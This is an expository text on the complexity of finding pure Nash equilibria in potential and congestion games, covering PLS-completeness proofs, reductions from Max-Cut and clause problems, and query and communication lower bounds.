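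In *How Easy Is Local Search?*, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) asked how hard it is to find a local optimum by any method, not just by following improving moves. Part of their motivation was a question from Donald Knuth about choosing columns of a matrix, where any local optimum is enough but the global optimum is NP-hard to find. Similarly, any local optimum of a game's potential is a pure equilibrium, although the global optimum may be NP-hard to find.

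### Three tasks that define local search

In a local search problem, each input comes with a finite set of solutions. Every solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the aim is to find a local optimum, meaning a solution with no better neighbour. The problem belongs to the class PLS, for polynomial local search, if polynomial-time algorithms exist for three tasks:

1. produce some solution to start from;
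2. compute the value of any given solution;
3. given a solution, find a better neighbour or report that there is none.

Congestion games fit this description. The solutions are the profiles, two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy, and the value is Rosenthal's potential, where lower is better. For the first task, an algorithm can give every player the first strategy on their list. For the second, it computes the potential by adding at most $n$ delays per resource, where $n$ is the number of players. For the third, it runs the usual check for an equilibrium, which also finds an improving move if there is one. The local optima are exactly the pure equilibria.

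A concise game with an exact potential also fits, even if the potential isn't given. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) compute the potential at any profile from the payoffs. They switch the players one at a time from a fixed profile to that one and add up the movers' gains, which takes only $2n$ payoff evaluations.

Ordinal potentials are less convenient because they can't be computed by adding up payoff changes. Milchtaich's constructions give a potential for every finite game with the finite improvement property, but computing one requires tracing a huge number of moves. Fabrikant and colleagues asked whether some games with this property have no potential computable in polynomial time. The argument that places congestion games in PLS would not apply to such games.

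The standard local search algorithm starts from the first task's answer and repeats the third. Each step is fast, but the number of steps can be exponential, so being in PLS does not make a problem easy.

### Why finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that could get each answer to it in a single step could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Johnson and colleagues proved that no problem in PLS is NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

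Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, it is a short certificate that the answer is yes. If none exists, no known kind of certificate for the answer no is always short, and most complexity theorists believe that there isn't one.

Suppose that finding pure equilibria of congestion games were NP-hard. A fast procedure could then decide whether any given formula has a satisfying assignment, using equilibria of a series of congestion games. If we ran it on a formula with no satisfying assignment and recorded each game and the equilibrium supplied for it, the record would be short because the procedure is fast. Anyone could check the record by repeating the procedure's steps and confirming that no player could gain by switching in any of the recorded equilibria.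 The record would therefore be a short certificate that the formula has no satisfying assignment, so NP would equal coNP.

This argument works because every potential game has a pure equilibrium and a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. A game without a potential may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one can be NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves this for network congestion games in which players control different amounts of traffic. Ackermann and Skopalik (2008), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games*, proved it for network congestion games in which players differ in how much they mind each road, even with only two players.

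If P equalled NP, an algorithm could find a local optimum of any PLS problem in polynomial time. Showing that no fast algorithm exists for pure equilibria would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The available evidence that the problem is hard comes instead from comparing it with other problems.

### Reductions and complete problems

A reduction from one local search problem, $L$, to another, $K$, consists of two polynomial-time translations. One turns every input of $L$ into an input of $K$, and the other turns any local optimum of that new input back into a local optimum of the original input. A fast algorithm for $K$ therefore gives a fast algorithm for $L$.

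A problem is PLS-complete if it is in PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PLS. Reductions can be chained, so a problem in PLS is complete if a known complete problem reduces to it.

Johnson and colleagues gave the first complete problem, which they called FLIP. An input is a Boolean circuit, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. A solution is a setting of the circuit's input bits, and its value is the circuit's output read as a binary number. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The proof that FLIP is complete is long because it must combine the algorithms for all three tasks into one circuit that only computes a value.

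An instance of FLIP can be viewed as a game in which each input bit is a player with two strategies and every player's payoff is the circuit's output. Its pure equilibria are the local optima of the FLIP instance, so finding one is PLS-complete for identical-interest games whose payoffs are computed by a circuit.

Ahunbay and colleagues derive from a 1992 result by Pardalos and Jha that the problem remains complete even when the common payoff is much simpler, a sum of weights for single players and pairs. The game with $n$ groups and the hub player $c$ has this form, but its layout makes it easy to solve.

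*PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) considers a common payoff made of ranked clauses, each worth more than all the lower-ranked ones together. Finding a local optimum is PLS-complete when each clause involves four variables. With two variables per clause, the problem is easy because a greedy method finds even the global optimum. It goes through the clauses from highest to lowest rank and keeps each one that can be satisfied together with all those already kept.

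A fast algorithm for pure equilibria would yield a fast algorithm for every local search problem, including many with no obvious connection to games. As Johnson and colleagues pointed out, linear programming is also a local search problem, so the algorithm would have to solve linear programs in polynomial time, as the ellipsoid method does. But completeness concerns the worst inputs. Johnson and colleagues noted that in all the reported experiments with popular local search methods, finding a local optimum took a very reasonable amount of time.

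### From clauses to congestion games

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete by a reduction from a problem about weighted clauses. Each clause contains three variables and is satisfied if their values are not all equal. The aim is to find an assignment in which no change to a single variable reduces the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses. Schäffer and Yannakakis had already proved this problem PLS-complete by an intricate reduction from FLIP.

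The translation into a game turns each clause of weight $w$ into two resources, a "true" copy and a "false" copy. A copy costs nothing when it has one or two users and costs each user $w$ when it has three. Each variable becomes a player who uses either the true copies of all the clauses that contain the variable or the false copies of all those clauses. A clause adds to the players' costs only when its three variables have the same value, because only then do all three players use the same copy.

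A copy with three users adds $0 + 0 + w = w$ to Rosenthal's potential, and a copy with fewer adds nothing, so the potential is the total weight of the violated clauses.

Suppose there are four variables and three clauses: $\{1,2,3\}$ with weight 5, $\{2,3,4\}$ with weight 3 and $\{1,2,4\}$ with weight 4. All the variables start as true.

| Variables 1, 2, 3, 4 | Violated clauses | Costs of players 1, 2, 3, 4 | Potential |
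|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T, T | all three | 9, 12, 8, 7 | 12 |
| F, T, T, T | $\{2,3,4\}$ | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| F, F, T, T | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Player 1 switches to false, which lowers both its cost and the potential by 9. Player 2 then moves, which lowers both its cost and the potential by 3. Every player's cost is now 0, so play stops. Reading each player's strategy as a truth value turns the equilibrium back into a truth assignment.

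The same steps work for any list of clauses. The game has two resources per clause, so writing it down takes little longer than reading the list. A player gains by switching exactly when changing the player's variable reduces the total weight of violated clauses, so every pure equilibrium gives a local optimum of the clause problem. A fast algorithm for finding pure equilibria in congestion games would therefore solve the clause problem quickly, and through it every problem in PLS.

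An equilibrium may violate clauses that another assignment would satisfy. This can happen with two-variable clauses, which work in the same way as longer ones except that a copy has cost $w$ as soon as it has two users. For example, suppose four variables form a ring, with a clause of weight 1 for each pair of neighbours, and variables 1 and 2 are true while variables 3 and 4 are false. Each player has cost 1 and would still have cost 1 after switching, so this is an equilibrium, with potential 2. Alternating true and false around the ring would reduce the potential to 0.

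With two variables per clause, this is the weighted Max-Cut game, with the variables as nodes and the clauses as edges. Replacing each clause of weight $w$ by a triangle whose edges each have weight $w$ turns three-variable clauses into Max-Cut as well. If the clause's variables are not all equal, exactly two of these edges run between the sides, and otherwise none does. The cut weight is therefore always twice the satisfied weight. In the example, the final split puts 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, and the edges between the sides weigh $5 + 4 + 8 + 7 = 24$, twice the total clause weight of 12.

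### Symmetric games

Each player in the clause game has a different pair of strategies, but Fabrikant and colleagues showed that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game remains PLS-complete when all players have the same strategies. Their construction puts everyone's strategies in a common pool. For each original player, it adds a new resource, called a tag, to all the strategies that came from that player. A tag causes no delay for a single user, but if two or more players share it, each of them incurs a very large delay $M$.

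In the example, the pool has eight strategies with four different tags, and $M = 13$ is large enough. If two players share a tag, then some other tag is unused, because there are four players and four tags. Each of the two has a cost of at least 13, and either could reduce it to at most 12, the total weight of the clauses, by switching to a strategy with the unused tag. So at an equilibrium each tag has exactly one user. Treating the user of variable 1's tag as player 1, and so on, gives an equilibrium of the original game.

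This construction does not carry over to networks. Adding tagged roads from a common origin to each player's old origin, and from each player's old destination to a common destination, would let a traveller enter at one player's origin and leave at another's destination. Such a route corresponds to no strategy in the original game. If a similar construction did work, every problem in PLS would be solvable in polynomial time, because minimum-cost flow finds an equilibrium that quickly when all travellers share both endpoints.

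### Why networks need a harder proof

Network congestion games are PLS-complete when travellers have different origins and destinations, but the proof is much harder than for general congestion games. The description of a general congestion game lists each player's strategies, so a reduction can give each player exactly two, one for "true" and one for "false". In a network, a player may use any path from origin to destination. If the clause resources become roads, a player can start on the "true" route and then switch to the "false" route or to another player's route, and the resulting path doesn't correspond to any truth assignment.

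Fabrikant and colleagues had to rule out every such hybrid. To do so, they reworked the whole reduction from FLIP to the clause problem, added new kinds of clauses, and set the road delays so that each player's two intended routes are strictly the shortest. They described the original reduction as possibly the most complex in the literature, apart from the proof of the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs.

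Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, gave a much shorter proof that starts from Max-Cut and passes through what they call threshold games. Each player in a threshold game chooses to be "in" or "out". A player who is out has a fixed cost, and a player who is in has a cost equal to the total weight of their edges to neighbours who are also in. The fixed cost is half the total weight of the player's edges, so at an equilibrium at least half of each player's edge weight goes to neighbours who made the other choice, as a local optimum of Max-Cut requires.

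In a triangle with edge weights 4 for AB, 3 for BC and 2 for AC, the costs of being out are 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 2.5 for C. If everyone starts in, A's cost is 6, so A leaves. C's cost is now 3, from the edge to B, so C leaves too. B is then alone inside with cost 0, and neither A nor C gains by returning. The edges between B and the other two weigh 7 in total, which is the largest cut in this triangle.

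The next step puts this game on a grid of one-way roads that lead right or down. Player A travels from the left end of row 1 to the bottom of column 1, B from row 2 to column 2, and C from row 3 to column 3. Roads down have no delay. A road to the right has a delay of 18 in row 1, 36 in row 2 and 54 in row 3, where 18 is the sum of all the delays in the threshold game.

Moving right costs more in lower rows, so the lowest-cost route through the grid goes right first and then down. Going down first would cost B 18 more, which exceeds what B could save by avoiding other players. Each player therefore has only one sensible route, which rules out hybrids. Any two of these routes meet at exactly one junction. The junction where A and B meet costs each of them 4 if both pass through, and the other two junctions work the same way, with costs of 2 and 3.

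Finally, each player gets a private direct road that costs as much as the roads on the player's grid route plus the cost of being out. This comes to 3 for A, 39.5 for B and 110.5 for C. Choosing between the grid and the direct road is now the same as choosing between in and out. The construction works for any number of players, and Ackermann and colleagues extended the result to two-way roads.

Network games can be hard even with very few players, because the number of routes can be exponential in the size of the network. Ackermann and Skopalik proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete with three players when some roads are closed to some of them, as when lorries may not use a narrow street. They could not settle the case in which the number of players is fixed and every player may use every road.

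### Potential games contain all of PLS

PLS-completeness means that any problem in PLS can be reduced to finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game, but the equilibrium must then be translated back into a local optimum. Fabrikant and colleagues proved a closer connection for games with ordinal potentials. For every problem in PLS and every input, there is such a game whose pure equilibria are exactly the local optima of that input, and its number of players is polynomial in the length of the input.

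Each player in this game corresponds to a position in a written solution, and the player's strategies include the symbols that can stand there. For Max-Cut this gives the party affiliation game, where one player's move is one step of local search. In other problems, a single step changes many symbols. For example, replacing two legs of a travelling salesman's tour can rearrange a large part of the list of cities. One player can't do that, so the proof turns the step into a sequence of moves. A lead player moves first, and the others follow until the new solution is in place.

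Given this result, a fast method that relies only on the existence of a potential is unlikely, because it would also have to find local optima quickly in every problem in PLS. A fast algorithm has to use something else about the game, such as all travellers sharing an origin and a destination.

### Finding the equilibrium that play would reach

So far, any equilibrium has counted as an answer, but an economist may want to know where play will end up from a given starting profile. Johnson and colleagues gave a simple example of how much harder this can be.

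We can read each truth assignment for a logical formula with $n$ variables as a binary number between 0 and $2^n - 1$. An assignment that satisfies the formula has cost 0, and any other assignment's cost is its own number. Each number's only neighbour is the number one below it, and 0 has no neighbour. Suppose there are three variables and only 011, the number 3, satisfies the formula. Local search starting at 7 moves to 6, 5, 4 and then 3, where the cost is 0 and the search stops. If no assignment satisfied the formula, the search would continue to 0.

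A method that predicts where this walk ends would therefore decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard. (We can assume that 0 does not satisfy the formula, since that is easy to check in advance.) But finding some local optimum is trivial, because 0 is always one.

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that, in congestion games, finding an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given profile is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can simulate play while storing only the current profile. It is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because a sequence of moves can carry out a long computation, with the profile as the memory and each move changing it slightly. The result holds for general congestion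 games, symmetric ones, and network games whose players have different endpoints. It doesn't depend on the order of moves, since any reachable equilibrium is an acceptable answer.

The proof uses what Schäffer and Yannakakis called tight reductions. These preserve enough of the structure of the paths that both this hardness and exponentially long paths carry over from one problem to another. The reduction from Max-Cut to threshold games is also tight. Ackermann and colleagues concluded that even in threshold games, where each player has two strategies, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether best responses can lead from one given profile to another.

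Finding some equilibrium is therefore probably much easier than finding one that play would reach. A fast algorithm for finding pure equilibria would not in general predict the outcome of play, unless every problem in PSPACE were also easy.

### Max-Cut games by number of neighbours

Schäffer and Yannakakis's proof that local Max-Cut is complete uses graphs where some nodes have many neighbours. Later work has looked for the smallest limit on neighbours per node at which the problem is still hard.

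| Most neighbours per player | Longest improvement path | Finding a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | order of $n^2$ moves | polynomial time |
| 4 | exponential | open |
| 5 | exponential | PLS-complete |

When each player has at most three neighbours, Poljak's bound on the length of play shows that following the moves reaches an equilibrium in polynomial time. Loebl had earlier found a polynomial-time algorithm that does not use local search. *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) proves by a reduction from FLIP that the problem is PLS-complete when players have at most five neighbours.

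Their starting graph contains two copies of the circuit from FLIP. Every node in it with more than five neighbours compares two binary numbers. Suppose the numbers are 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary. The node has a pair of neighbours for each digit, and the edges to these pairs have weights 4, 2 and 1 from the first digit to the last. One neighbour in each pair holds the first number's digit, and the other holds the opposite of the second number's digit.

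If the two digits are equal, the pair's neighbours are on opposite sides and cancel out. At the first digit, 1 and 0, both neighbours are on side 1 and together push the comparing node to side 0 with weight 8. At the second digit, 0 and 1, both are on side 0 and push it to side 1 with weight 4. The first push is stronger because each digit's weight is at least twice the next, so the node ends up on side 0 if the first number is larger and on side 1 if it is smaller. For a circuit with long outputs, such a node needs many neighbours, and Elsässer and Tscheuschner replaced it with a chain of nodes that have at most five neighbours each.

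Monien and Tscheuschner showed how to build, for any Boolean circuit, a graph in which each node has at most four neighbours and the output nodes show the circuit's correct result at every local optimum. However, neither this construction nor the exponentially long paths in their graphs gives a reduction from a complete problem. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) still lists the four-neighbour case as open, as do Heimann and colleagues in October 2026.

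In the congestion game made from Max-Cut, a player with five neighbours uses five resources whichever strategy they choose. The result for five neighbours therefore implies that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even for congestion games in which no strategy contains more than five resources. New hardness proofs still often start from Local Max-Cut. For example, *Compensation Design* (2026) reduces it to a game in which agents choose whether to take part and each agent adds less value the more others have joined.

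The hard cases depend on precisely chosen weights. Elsässer and Tscheuschner also proved that if one adds a little random noise to every weight, then with high probability every improvement path has polynomial length, provided the number of neighbours per player grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of players.

### Asking for more than an equilibrium

Some pure equilibria look unreasonable. Suppose two players each get 1 if player 1 chooses top and player 2 chooses left, and 0 otherwise. Bottom-right is an equilibrium, because neither player can change the payoff by switching alone. But if there is any chance that player 2 will choose left by mistake, player 1 does better with top. Likewise, player 2 does better with left if there is any chance that player 1 will choose top by mistake.

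Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is defined using modified games in which every player must give each strategy a probability of at least some small $\varepsilon$. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. In the example, only top-left is perfect. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium is stricter, because it also requires players to make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones.

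Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, proved that finding a pure perfect equilibrium in a concise potential game is PLS-complete, and so is finding a pure proper one. Hardness follows directly from the earlier results, since every perfect or proper equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The new result is that finding either refinement is no harder than finding a pure Nash equilibrium.

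To show this, the proof runs local search in the modified game without choosing a value for $\varepsilon$. Payoffs become polynomials in $\varepsilon$. To compare two of them for very small $\varepsilon$, the proof compares their constant terms, then, if those are equal, their coefficients of $\varepsilon$, then those of $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. For example, when player 2 plays left with probability $\varepsilon$, top earns $\varepsilon$ and bottom earns 0. The constant terms are equal, but top has the larger coefficient of $\varepsilon$, so top is better. The potential is also a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, and each improving move raises it in the same ordering.

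It is easy to check whether a given pure profile is an ordinary equilibrium, but NP-hard to check whether it is a perfect one, even with three players who all receive the same payoff. Finding a perfect equilibrium of such a game from its payoff table is still easy, because the highest entry in the modified game's table gives one.

### Asking for less than an equilibrium

The problem remains hard even if players only have to avoid their worst choice. A strategy is a worst response if every other strategy would give the player strictly more. With two strategies per player, avoiding the worst response is the same as playing a best response, so the problem is as hard as before. With ten strategies, the requirement seems much weaker, but Ahunbay and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of strategies per player, finding a profile in which nobody plays a worst response is PLS-complete in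 potential games, even in identical-interest games.

The proof starts from a hard game with two strategies per player and replaces each player with a group. If the new game is to have three strategies per player, each group has 144 players. A fixed rule turns the group's 144 choices into one of the original player's two strategies, and everyone in the group receives the original player's payoff. Giving each strategy in the original game a duplicate would not prove the result, because no strategy would then be strictly worse than all the others, and every profile would be an acceptable answer.

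The rule must ensure that, whatever the group is doing, at least one member would change the group's decision by switching to either of their two alternatives. If the original player could gain by switching, that member would gain from both alternatives, so they are playing a worst response. Therefore, if nobody in the new game plays a worst response, no original player can gain by switching, and the groups' decisions form a pure equilibrium of the original game.

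It is easy to prove that such rules exist but hard to write one down. Taking the parity of the sum of the members' choices, numbered 0, 1 and 2, does not work, because when everyone plays 0 or 2, each member can switch to the other without changing the parity. Ahunbay and colleagues choose the decision for each combination of choices at random. A given member then has the required power with probability 1/4, and the chance that none of the 144 does is about $10^{-18}$.

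There are about $10^{69}$ combinations, so some will almost certainly fail. But whether one combination fails is independent of what happens at nearly all the others, so the Lovász Local Lemma guarantees that some rule works for every combination. The size of the group depends only on the number of strategies, so the new game has 144 times as many players as the old one, however large the old one is.

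The demand becomes easy to meet if a few players may break it. At most one of a player's strategies is a worst response to what the others are doing. If everyone chooses at random from ten strategies, on average at least 90% of players avoid their worst response. Ahunbay and colleagues show that drawing and checking $n + 1$ random profiles in an $n$-player game has at least a 50% chance of finding one in which at least 90% of players do so. This works in every concise game, with or without a potential. For concise games in general, guaranteeing any share above 90% is NP-hard.

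## How much must players learn about each other's payoffs to reach equilibrium?

PLS-completeness is evidence that pure equilibria are hard to compute, but it rests on the unproven belief that some problems in PLS have no fast algorithm. Two other models give lower bounds without this assumption, because they count information instead of computing steps. In the query model, an algorithm can learn the payoffs only by asking for a chosen player's payoff at a chosen profile. In the communication model, each player knows only their own payoffs, and the players exchange messages until they agree on an equilibrium. Babichenko (2019), in *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)*, counts the queries or bits needed in the worst case over all games of a given size and places no limit on computation. A randomised method must succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every game.

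In a game with $n$ players and two strategies each, $n \cdot 2^n$ queries reveal the whole payoff table, so no method needs more. If the game has a potential, far fewer might be enough.

### Sampling before climbing

In an identical-interest game, a single query gives the potential at a profile. The $N = 2^n$ profiles are the corners of an $n$-dimensional hypercube, and each has $n$ neighbours. Climbing from an arbitrary profile can take a number of moves proportional to $N$, as on the snakes described earlier.

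In 1983, David Aldous found that random sampling shortens local search. His method, as Aaronson describes it in *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments*, queries about $\sqrt{nN}$ profiles at random and starts from the best of them. It then repeatedly queries all the neighbours of the current profile and moves to the best one, until no neighbour is better.

If the method samples $t$ profiles, on average only about $N/t$ profiles are better than the best sample. Each step of the climb reaches a better profile, so the climb takes at most about $N/t$ steps on average, and each step uses $n$ queries. The total, $t + nN/t$, is smallest when $t = \sqrt{nN}$. With thirty players, the method samples about 180,000 profiles and then climbs for at most about 6,000 steps on average. That takes about 360,000 queries in a game with about a billion profiles. In other exact potential games, $2n$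 payoffs are enough to compute the potential at a profile, so the number of queries rises by a factor of at most $2n$.

Aldous also proved that no method can do much better, using a game built from a random walk. The walk starts at a random profile and at each step switches the strategy of one randomly chosen player, until it has visited every profile. Everyone's payoff at a profile is minus the number of steps the walk took to first reach it. The starting point is the only pure equilibrium, because every other profile has a better neighbour, the one from which the walk first reached it.

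After on the order of $n \log n$ steps, the walk's position is almost independent of where it began, so a profile first reached much later reveals almost nothing about the starting point. The walk reaches at most about $\sqrt{N}$ profiles early enough for their payoff to be above $-\sqrt{N}$, and a random query finds one of them with a probability of only about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Until that happens, each query is, in Aaronson's words, a "stab in the dark". Tracing the walk backwards from a later profile could take more than $\sqrt{N}$ steps.

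Aldous's lower bound was $2^{n/2}$ up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential. In *New upper and lower bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search*, Zhang raised it to the order of $\sqrt{n} \cdot 2^{n/2}$, which matches the number of queries Aldous's method makes up to a constant factor. In *The Sharp Power Law of Local Search on Expanders*, Brânzei, Choo and Recker (2023) note that Zhang's proof uses a walk designed not to cross its own path.

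Methods that make no random choices need far more queries. Aaronson recounts an argument by Llewellyn, Tovey and Trick in which an opponent answers each query by making up a payoff higher than the last. The equilibrium can still be among the unqueried profiles, at least until the queried ones cut the hypercube into separate parts. The opponent then continues in the largest part. The smallest set of queries that makes such a cut is essentially every profile in which exactly half the players choose their first strategy. With thirty players, there are about 155 million of these.

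Babichenko credits Noam Nisan with a 2009 proof that finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game takes $2^n$ queries, up to smaller factors. This figure can hold only for methods without randomness, because Aldous's randomized method needs only about $2^{n/2}$. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of players, $n$.

### When players know their own payoffs

Query bounds do not carry over to the communication model, where players start with much more information. In an identical-interest game, every player knows everyone's payoffs, so they can all find the highest one without exchanging a message. In another example, from Babichenko, one of a player's $m$ strategies gives a payoff of 1 whatever the opponent does, and the others give 0. An algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $m$ to find that strategy, but the player already knows which one it is.

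Players can simulate any query method by announcing each payoff it queries. The number of digits they announce is then at most the number of queries times the number of digits per payoff, so dividing a lower bound on communication by the digits per payoff gives a lower bound on queries.

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, derived exponential lower bounds on communication from the disjointness problem. In that problem, two people each hold a secret subset of the same list and must decide whether their subsets share an item. In the worst case, they must exchange as many bits as the list has items. Hart and Mansour split the $n$ players of a game into halves and give each half a secret set of profiles. Everyone in a half gets 2 if the current profile is in that half's set. Otherwise, two of its members play matching pennies, so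 one of them can gain by switching. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some profile is in both sets, so deciding whether there is one takes on the order of $2^n$ bits.

A more elaborate construction, with four strategies per player, produces games that have the finite improvement property when the two sets overlap and no pure equilibrium when they don't. A procedure that found equilibria in games with this property using little communication would also solve the disjointness problem, because its failure to find one would show that the sets are disjoint. Finding a pure equilibrium in games with the property therefore requires on the order of $2^{n/2}$ bits of communication.

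### Cheap checks and expensive searches

Hart and Mansour's proof relies on the difficulty of telling a game with a potential from a game with no equilibrium. If the potential has to be exact, the two are easy to tell apart, because players can test for an exact potential with very few bits, as *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) shows.

For a two-player game to have an exact potential, the gains around every four-move loop must sum to zero. Each player can add up their own gains around each loop, and player 1's total must always be minus player 2's. In the loop from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the totals are 2 and −2, while in matching pennies they are both 2. If each player has 1,000 strategies, there are about 250 billion loops, but the players don't need to exchange all their totals. Player 2 reverses the signs of their own totals, and then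 the players check whether the two lists match. They use shared coin tosses to select about half of the binary digits, and player 1 announces whether the selected digits in their list contain an odd or even number of ones. Player 2 works out the same for their own list. If the lists differ anywhere, the two answers differ with probability 1/2, so twenty checks with fresh coin tosses miss a difference about once in a million times.

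Testing for an ordinal potential takes a lot of communication between the players, as this small game by Babichenko and colleagues shows. Only player 1 knows $x$ and only player 2 knows $y$, and each value is either 0 or 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, $y$ | $x$, 1 |

Improving moves loop if and only if $x = y = 2$. A large table can contain many such blocks, each with its own $x$ and $y$, and with bonuses that prevent loops between blocks. The game then has an ordinal potential exactly when no block has $x = y = 2$, so deciding whether it has one is the disjointness problem again.

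Checking a proposed equilibrium takes little communication in any game, since each player only has to announce whether they would gain by switching. Babichenko and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium can take far more, even in an exact potential game. Suppose a game has $2n$ players with two strategies each, and Alice knows the payoffs of half the players while Bob knows the payoffs of the other half. Even if they know that the game has an exact potential, and even if they use randomness, they must exchange at least $2^{cn}$ bits to find a pure equilibrium, where $c$ is some positive constant. If Alice and Bob are themselves the two players and have $N$ strategies each, they need at least $N^c$ bits.

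The theorem also holds for a version of the problem that has an answer for every game, in which Alice and Bob may either name a pure equilibrium or point out a loop whose gains do not sum to zero. They can check either answer with little communication. An exact potential game has no such loop, so there they still have to find an equilibrium.

### Climbing a sum that nobody knows

The proof starts from a local search problem on a graph that Alice and Bob both know. For each vertex $v$, Alice has a secret number $f_A(v)$ and Bob has a secret number $f_B(v)$. They want a vertex where the sum $f_A + f_B$ is at least as large as at every neighbour. On a hypercube with $N$ vertices, they must exchange at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ bits to find one, so Aldous's method is close to the best possible here as well.

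To prove this, Babichenko and colleagues use a puzzle for which Göös and Pitassi had established a lower bound. Each vertex of a directed graph without cycles is labelled true or false. Vertices with no incoming arrows are true, and those with no outgoing arrows are false. The task is to find a false vertex whose predecessors are all true. Alice holds three possible labels for each vertex, and only Bob knows which one is real.

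To turn this into local search, the proof makes three copies of each vertex, one for each of Alice's labels. Alice's number for a copy is higher the earlier its vertex comes in the graph, with a large bonus if the label is false. Bob heavily penalizes copies with the wrong labels. A false vertex with true predecessors is then a local maximum, because its predecessors lack the bonus and its successors come later in the graph. No other vertex is a local maximum. The proof then embeds this graph in a hypercube.

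The next step is to turn the search into a game in which each player chooses a vertex and reports their own secret numbers for that vertex and its neighbours. A player gets a large reward for reporting truthfully, and both get a large reward if their vertices are the same or adjacent. Each player also receives their own secret number for their own vertex, plus the number each player reports for the other's vertex. Alice's payoff depends on Bob's secret numbers only through his report, which is part of his strategy, so her payoff table reveals none of them. If each player's payoff were instead $f_A + f_B$, both would know the whole sum from their own payoffs.

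Every term in these payoffs is either common to both players or depends only on the player's own strategy, so the game has an exact potential. Suppose the graph has three vertices in a row, with these numbers:

| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's number | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob's number | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Both players start at vertex 1 and report truthfully. Alice gains 3 by moving to vertex 2, and Bob gains 3 by following. Alice then gains 2 by moving to vertex 3, because Bob's reported number rises by 4 while hers falls by 2. Bob also gains 2 by following, and play stops at the vertex with the highest sum. In general, the pure equilibria are exactly the truthful profiles in which both players choose the same local maximum of the sum.

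In the version with many players, two teams replace Alice and Bob, and each team member sets one binary digit of the team's vertex or report. Moving to a neighbouring vertex changes one digit, but the team can't rewrite its report at the same moment, and an outdated report would lose the reward for truthfulness. Each team therefore reports the numbers for every vertex within two steps. After a move, the report still covers the new vertex and all its neighbours, and the team can update the rest later. A $d$-dimensional hypercube then takes on the order of $d^3$ players, which gives a bound of only $2^{c\sqrt[3]{n}}$ bits for $n$ players. Babichenko and colleagues then lay the graph out more sparsely, so that a team never reports more than 73 numbers. This makes the number of players proportional to $d$ and gives the bound of $2^{cn}$.

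### Mixed equilibria

These games may also have mixed equilibria that do not correspond to any local maximum, so the theorem does not rule out finding a mixed equilibrium with little communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of an exact potential game takes at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ bits of communication with $n$ players and two strategies each, and at least $N^{c'}$ bits with two players and $N$ strategies each, where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. The same bounds apply to the number of payoff queries.

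In their construction, two players each choose a point in a region. Both lose more the farther apart their points are, and each has a small incentive to choose a point where a function $\phi$ is low. If one player randomises, the other's best reply lies near the average of the points the first might choose, so the players stay close together. The small incentive then leads them to a local minimum of $\phi$. The function is built so that finding a local minimum means finding the end of a long hidden line in a graph. As in the pure case, each player has only part of the information about $\phi$ and gets a reward for reporting it truthfully.

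The square root comes from the version with two strategies per player. A separate team of players represents each coordinate of a point by the share of its members who choose 1. The team must be large enough for this share to stay almost constant even when its members randomise, so a game with $n$ players has room for only about $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates.

The upper bounds for finding a mixed equilibrium are much higher than the lower bounds. Announcing the whole payoff table takes $2^{O(n)}$ bits, so the exponent lies between the order of $\sqrt{n}$ and the order of $n$. With two players, best responses stop after at most $2N$ moves, and announcing them takes about $N$ bits, up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound is $N^c$. For two-player games without a potential, Göös and Rubinstein proved that the players must communicate almost the entire table. Their proof encodes information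 in mixed strategies, and Babichenko and Rubinstein expect potential games to need new ideas because these games always have pure equilibria.

### What this says about learning

Economists call a rule for adjusting strategies uncoupled if each player uses only their own payoffs and what they have seen the others do. Improving moves and fictitious play are both uncoupled. A player choosing between two strategies reveals at most one bit per round, so $2n$ such players reveal at most $2n$ bits per round. If finding an equilibrium takes $2^{cn}$ bits, no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to find one in fewer than $2^{cn}/(2n)$ rounds.

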